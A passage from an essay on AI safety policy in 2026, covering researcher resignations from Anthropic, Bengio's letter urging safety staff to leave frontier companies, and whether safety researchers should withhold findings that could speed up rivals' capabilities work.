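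Other people called for individuals to withdraw. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Coxon accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon had worked on capabilities, so by leaving he did what Soares had asked for in 2023.

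A month later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio made a broader appeal in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time because of "motivated reasoning", and says that ChatGPT made this impossible to keep up. He accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough. Safety researchers who leave lose that access, but they also stop supplying the company with findings that might help it develop its next model.

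Alexander opposes asking careful companies and their staff to stop on their own. If governments don't agree on a pause, Alexander wants those companies to be as far ahead as possible and to have strong alignment teams.

These strategies imply different publication habits. People working for a global pause need the public and politicians to see evidence of danger. People relying on a careful company's lead have more reason to keep useful methods from its rivals. If the lead is two months and a published method saves the rivals two weeks, the company loses nearly a quarter of its time for final alignment work.

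AI's growing role in AI research makes the calculation less obvious. METR thought AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. At that rate, a paper that once saved a capabilities team a month would save it half a month. If safety researchers also work twice as fast, they lose as much work in that half month as they used to lose in a month, which is 1 unit in the earlier example. If AI makes them only 1.5 times as fast, they lose 0.75 units. Automation therefore reduces this loss only if it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and that difference would itself be bad for safety.

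### Whether anyone published differently

The events of 2026 changed what people asked companies to disclose, but there is little sign that those events changed what safety researchers published. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are building. Benton, who was about to join METR, wants companies to reveal more about how fast their models are improving and to report safety incidents and near misses. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that in October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public.

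In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post from November, Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton wants to close the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can see, and thinks this gap also fuels the race. None of these proposals addresses whether an independent researcher should publish a result that might advance capabilities, so a person could support all of them and still keep a cheaper training method private.

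The pause in cryptography research, the best-documented new case of withholding in 2026, was mainly about security rather than concern over speeding up AI progress. Google DeepMind's embargo is older, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers were still releasing code in 2026. Organisations made these decisions, so they don't show that individual researchers had changed their habits.

Counting safety papers also would not show whether researchers are withholding a larger share of their work, because the field has grown. Suppose researchers finished 100 projects in 2022 and published 80 of them, then finished 400 in 2026 and published 280. The number of papers would have grown to 3.5 times its 2022 level, while the share of projects published fell from 80% to 70%. Detecting that fall would require knowing about the projects that researchers finished and kept private, and the most secretive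 researchers are the least likely to disclose theirs.
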